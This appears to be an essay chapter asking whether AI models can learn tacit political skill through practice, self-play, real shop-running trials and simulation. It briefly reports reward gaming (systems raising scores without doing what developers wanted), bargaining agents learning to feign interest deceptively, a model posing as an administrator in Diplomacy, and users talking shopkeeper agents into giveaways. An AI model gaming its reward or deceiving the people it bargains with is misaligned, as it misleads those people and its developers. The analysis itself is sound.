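A model that worked in a parliament for years could learn the members' habits too. Developers can put a model to work among people or let it practise against copies of itself, and the model can also ask questions. All of these methods can supply things that text leaves out, which conflicts with step 5 of the argument from tacit knowledge, that a learner from text cannot get the missing skill in another way. The methods work best where results are frequent and easy to interpret, and such results are rare in high politics.

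### Learning from results

David Silver led the team behind AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make a general case for practice:

1. Imitating people lets a system reach a competent level at many tasks.
2. Imitation alone probably cannot take it far beyond people, because human records do not contain discoveries that nobody has made.
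3. A system that acts and observes the results produces new data, and the data improve as the system does.

Therefore the most capable systems will learn mainly from their own experience.

One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 proofs from human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with software that checks each proof. It then became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

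Silver and Sutton therefore agree with Oakeshott that human text is not enough, but for a different reason. They are mainly concerned with what nobody knows yet, and he was concerned with what practitioners know but cannot write down. Practice could supply either, because a learner that finds out what works doesn't need anyone to explain it.

They also argue that the score should come from an action's results, not from an expert's opinion of it. Someone who eats a cake can judge the recipe better than an expert who only reads it. If campaign professionals scored a model's messages, the model would learn to write messages they like, but the professionals in Broockman's study could barely tell which messages worked. The model would learn better from scores based on a survey experiment on voters.

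Even a score based on results can mislead. Dharna and colleagues collect cases in which systems raised their scores without doing what their developers wanted. If a minister trained a model to raise her approval rating, it might learn to promise everything to everyone. Silver and Sutton suggest using feedback from users to adjust the score during training, which would help if the users noticed the problem in time.

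They acknowledge that earlier systems mastered games and simulations but not open-ended problems in the real world. They expect newer agents to handle such problems because these agents can act through computers and observe many kinds of results. Their examples include fitness, language learning and the search for stronger materials. Success in all three is easier to measure than political influence.

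### Playing against copies

In self-play, a system plays a game against a copy of itself, and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. The copy improves at the same rate, so the learner always has an opponent of about its own strength. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go this way, without any human games. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Silver recalls that over 40 days it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries. It then dropped some in favour of its own, which leading players now study.

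Libratus, a program that beat top poker professionals in 2017, sometimes bet about a hundred times what was already in the pot. Good players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players. Professionals have since adopted large bets in the right situations.

These results refute Oakeshott's claim that practical knowledge passes only from master to apprentice, at least for games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without a master or a book. But it practiced in a perfect simulator, because a program can apply the rules of Go exactly. A simulation of a parliament would have to model its members, and nobody has a complete set of rules for how they behave.

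Politics also requires a learner to know how other people usually behave, which Go does not. In a two-player game like Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an ideal strategy guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent, however that opponent plays. There is no such guarantee in games that involve cooperation. Suppose MPs treat silence after an offer as a request for a better one, while copies of a model treat it as agreement. Either convention works among those who share it, but a model that had practised only with copies of itself would mistake an MP's silence for agreement.

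In 2021, researchers at Meta trained a system called DORA to play Diplomacy without human data. It became better than people at a two-player version of the game, but in the seven-player version, its strategy was incompatible with those of systems that had learned from human games.

Meta's later system, Cicero, combined human records with self-play:

1. The developers took a language model and trained it further on messages from about 40,000 online games between people. They estimated which moves each writer had in mind, so that the model learned to write messages that fitted a given plan.
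2. They trained a separate network to predict the moves people would make.
3. They improved the choice of moves through self-play, with a penalty for straying from human play.

With this penalty, the probability of choosing an action a is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose it, Q(a) is how well it should turn out, and λ sets how strongly the system sticks to human habits. Suppose people make a cautious move 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and the bold move is worth one point more. If λ is 1, the system makes the bold move 23% of the time. If λ is 0.25, it does so 86% of the time.

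Cicero's self-play covered moves but not conversations, because simulating both would have taken too much computation. It therefore learned to talk from records of human conversations, and practice improved only its moves. This may help explain why it won so often but persuaded people only about half as often as people persuaded each other.

Practice of this kind can carry over to people the system has never met. Meta trained two versions of Diplodocus with a similar penalty and entered them in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Both had higher average scores than anyone else who played more than two games. This is good evidence for learning through self-play, though the players could not talk.

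Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, uses reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital. Such a system might do very well in mathematics, but it would have to learn human conventions from people before it could lead a political party.

### Practising conversation

Developers can also apply reinforcement learning to dialogue itself. In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues trained small models to bargain over books, hats and balls, first on human dialogues and then against each other. When both models kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language, so the researchers kept one fixed. The other learned, without being programmed to, to feign interest in an item it did not need so that it could give the item up later as a concession.

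More recently, Haofei Yu and colleagues trained a language model on role-played social situations such as negotiations (*Sotopia-RL*, 2025). A conversation can succeed despite a clumsy remark, so rewarding every remark in it would teach bad habits. They therefore estimated how much each remark had contributed to the outcome and rewarded it accordingly. They scored whether the speaker achieved its goal, but also other aspects of the conversation, such as its effect on the relationship. In the harder situations, the trained model scored 7.17 out of 10 for achieving its goals, better than earlier methods.

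Language models played the other characters and gave these scores, so the result does not show how well the training would work with people. Results with people could be very different. For example, a model that practised on other models might learn to pose as an administrator. This worked in Duffy's Diplomacy games, but a real ambassador would probably report the message.

### A shop, a boutique and a café

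Practice among real people avoids this problem. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, an AI safety company. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system, while people restocked the shelves.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Employees talked it into discounts and free goods. One employee asked why it offered an employee discount when 99% of its customers were employees. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

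Anthropic then switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including software for tracking customers and a display of what each item had cost. By December 2025 Claudius rarely had a losing week, according to Anthropic's report on this second phase, *Project Vend* (2025). One of the most useful changes was an instruction to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. So at least part of what Claudius had lacked was easy to put into words.

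Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic points out that Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Self-play has the same weakness when nothing outside the copies of the model reveals their mistakes.

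Claudius remained easy to exploit. It and Cash were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Many books mention that law, so the models did not lack the relevant text. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, that training, which is a kind of practice, had made them worse at bargaining.

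Journalists at The Wall Street Journal exploited this too, persuading an AI shopkeeper to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock (PYMNTS, *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons*, 2026). A later agent did better against about 25 of Fortune's editors and reporters. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

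Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that people could not do much better than the agent that now runs the office vending business. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he also said that shops and cafés are messier. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had not done so by August 2026. Bloomberg described one of its early mistakes in the headline *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reports losses but also satisfied staff.

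An agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm, which passed a Swedish labour inspection. In *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, Tuutti (2026) reported in November that the café has fewer than ten customers on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

Models do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending machine business, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500 and Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. These results aren't directly comparable with Luna's, because Luna runs on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a boutique is harder to run than a vending machine. Also, no one had a person manage the same shop or café with the same money, and many new shops with human managers lose money too.

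The office shop clearly improved, but it is hard to credit Claudius with learning on the job. Anthropic's staff noticed what went wrong and changed the model, the tools and the instructions. They did not train a model specifically to run a shop. Its customers, who were employees, also grew tired of pressing for deals. People learned most of the lasting lessons and built them into the system.

### What a model keeps

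A language model can keep what it learns on a job in its context window (the text it can take into account at one time), in notes, or in the adjustable numbers of its network. With the context window alone, the model can pick up a customer's habits during a conversation, but it loses them once the conversation ends or grows too long. *Why we need continual learning*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, calls this learning transient and points out that models do not absorb new experience into their networks after release.

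Notes last longer, and Claudius needed them because the shop's full history would not have fitted into its context window. But a model has to consult its notes at the right moment. In San Francisco, Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it for months, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Ryle's stupid chess player had likewise memorised maxims but failed to apply them when he needed them.

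Notes are also text, so a model that had begun to sense when a supplier was bluffing could pass on to its later self only what it could put into words. A retired whip writing his memoirs has the same problem. Whole transcripts would preserve more than summaries, but the model would still have to find and reread the right ones.

Developers can avoid this difficulty by changing the network itself. They can train a model further on records of its work and reward the decisions that turned out well, so that it learns without having to state the lesson. Anthropic suggested this for shopkeeping. It would also give models an advantage over people, because a company can train one model on the work of thousands of copies, while a party whip cannot learn everything a colleague learned over a career. However, the model learns only when its developers retrain it, and by then a parliament may have different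 members.

### Asking people who know

A model can sometimes get missing knowledge by asking for it. If a plotter tells a model that Owen owes her his seat, a private fact becomes text in the model's context window. Asking can also draw out what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but have not. Knowing what to ask is harder. A model could start by predicting, for example, that Owen will vote against the leader, and asking the plotter what might make that prediction wrong. It could also ask her to judge past cases, much as the police had Polanyi's witness pick out facial features from pictures.

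This requires people who are willing to talk and who tell the truth. Claudius was poor at judging whether people were telling the truth. When employees voted on a name for its new chief executive, one person said that his entire part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Anthropic reports that Claudius believed him without any evidence. After a further suggestion, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was the actual chief executive, and Anthropic's staff had to overrule it.

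A good whip would have asked how many independent sources there were. Suppose Owen is equally likely to rebel or stay loyal, and each informant is right 80% of the time. If one informant says he will rebel, the chance that he will rises to 80%. If a second informant independently reaches the same view, it rises to 94%, or 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04). If the second is only repeating the first, it stays at 80%. A model that treats the two reports as independent will then overestimate the chance of a rebellion, and rumours in a parliament often have a single source.

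The answers a model gets also depend on its standing. People lied to Cicero more than to each other, so a model that asked MPs about their intentions in its own name might get less honest answers than a whip would. It could instead ask through someone the MPs trust, though that person might not pass on everything.

### Five elections or ten thousand

A senator with a 30-year career faces about five elections, because each term lasts six years. A model can run thousands of simulated ones, but it learns only what the simulated voters get right. If σ is the typical error in what one election reveals about a tactic, n is the number of elections and b is the simulation's own bias, then

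expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

Simulating more elections reduces the second term and leaves the first untouched.

Suppose attack advertisements lower a candidate's vote share by one point, and each real election gives the senator an estimate of their effect that is typically wrong by five points. After five elections, her average estimate is still typically wrong by about 2.2 points (5/√5), and she has about a 67% chance of correctly concluding that the advertisements hurt her. Now suppose a model runs 10,000 simulated campaigns in which voters like the advertisements and give the candidate an extra point because of them. The model's average estimate will be wrong by about two points, slightly less than the senator's typical error, but it will almost certainly show that the advertisements help.

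Developers can check simulated voters against real ones with survey experiments, and correct the simulation where it fails. Without such checks, a simulation built from language models adds little information about people beyond what the models already contain, and it may repeat their mistakes. The simulated experts in Lamparth's wargame agreed with each other far too readily, so a model that practised on them might learn that cabinets are easy to lead. Simulation can still train a model to make better use of the information it has, for example by working through many possible replies to an offer.

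Counting elections also understates how much practice a senator gets. The Senate holds hundreds of recorded votes a year, and its members bargain and persuade every working day. A model could practise much of this work too, though some tasks would require a simulation more than others.

| Task | How often results come | What the result reveals | Where a model could practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording a fundraising email | Daily during a campaign | How much money each version raised | On the job |
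| Forecasting recorded votes | Up to hundreds of times a year | How each member voted | On the job, if it sees the whips' notes |
| Bargaining over a clause in a bill | Perhaps dozens of times a year | Whether the other side agreed, but not what else it would have accepted | On the job and in simulation |
| Winning an election | Every few years | Who won, but not which decisions mattered | Mostly in simulation |
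| Replacing a party leader | Once or twice in a career | Who won, but not whether another day would have been better | Mostly in simulation |
| Negotiating an end to a war | Rarely | Little that people agree on for years | Almost entirely in simulation |

For the tasks near the top, step 5 looks weak. A campaign could send different versions of an email to random groups of supporters, train a model on the resulting donations and repeat this every day. Neither the campaign nor the model would need a theory of why people give. For the tasks near the bottom, practice depends on simulations that nobody can check very well.

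### Opponents who learn too

A sceptic can accept the point for the cases at the top of the table and still object that the contests for great power are at the bottom, where there are few trials and each one changes the players. A leader who survives a challenge dismisses the plotters and watches for the next attempt, so even a perfect record of that challenge would describe a party that has since changed. Real practice has the same drawback, so more of it might not help much.

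Dharna and colleagues describe a small version of this problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. When AI agents played this game repeatedly, those that learned without considering how they affected each other kept betraying. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues trained agents to consider how their actions would change what the other agent learned. These agents discovered tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and betraying only in response to a betrayal.

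The gain from cooperating can be large. Suppose each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer scores 5 and the victim 0. Over ten rounds, two players who use tit for tat score 30 each. A player who always betrays scores only 14 against tit for tat. A later system by Chris Lu and colleagues found ways to extort its opponents that game theorists had described only about a decade earlier.

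So a learner can prepare for opponents who adapt. But these agents had two possible moves and could play as many rounds as they needed, whereas plotters have many more options and may get only one attempt. It is unclear how much of the skill would carry over to real plots.

Veteran politicians get equally few chances to replace a leader or end a war, so the sceptic's reply applies to them too. If they are good at these rare tasks, they probably built the skill from things they do often, such as bargaining and judging promises, which a model could also practise. If skill does not carry over from frequent tasks to rare ones, most veterans lack skill at the rare ones as well. The sceptic can answer that people also bring a lifetime of dealing with others, and perhaps some inborn ability to read them. Nobody has measured how much of what these provide a model gets from pretraining.

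Practice on real political work also requires permission. The whips' office tolerates some early mistakes from a new whip because it expects the whip to become good at the job. For a model to learn this way, a party would have to let it deal with real MPs on votes the party could lose.
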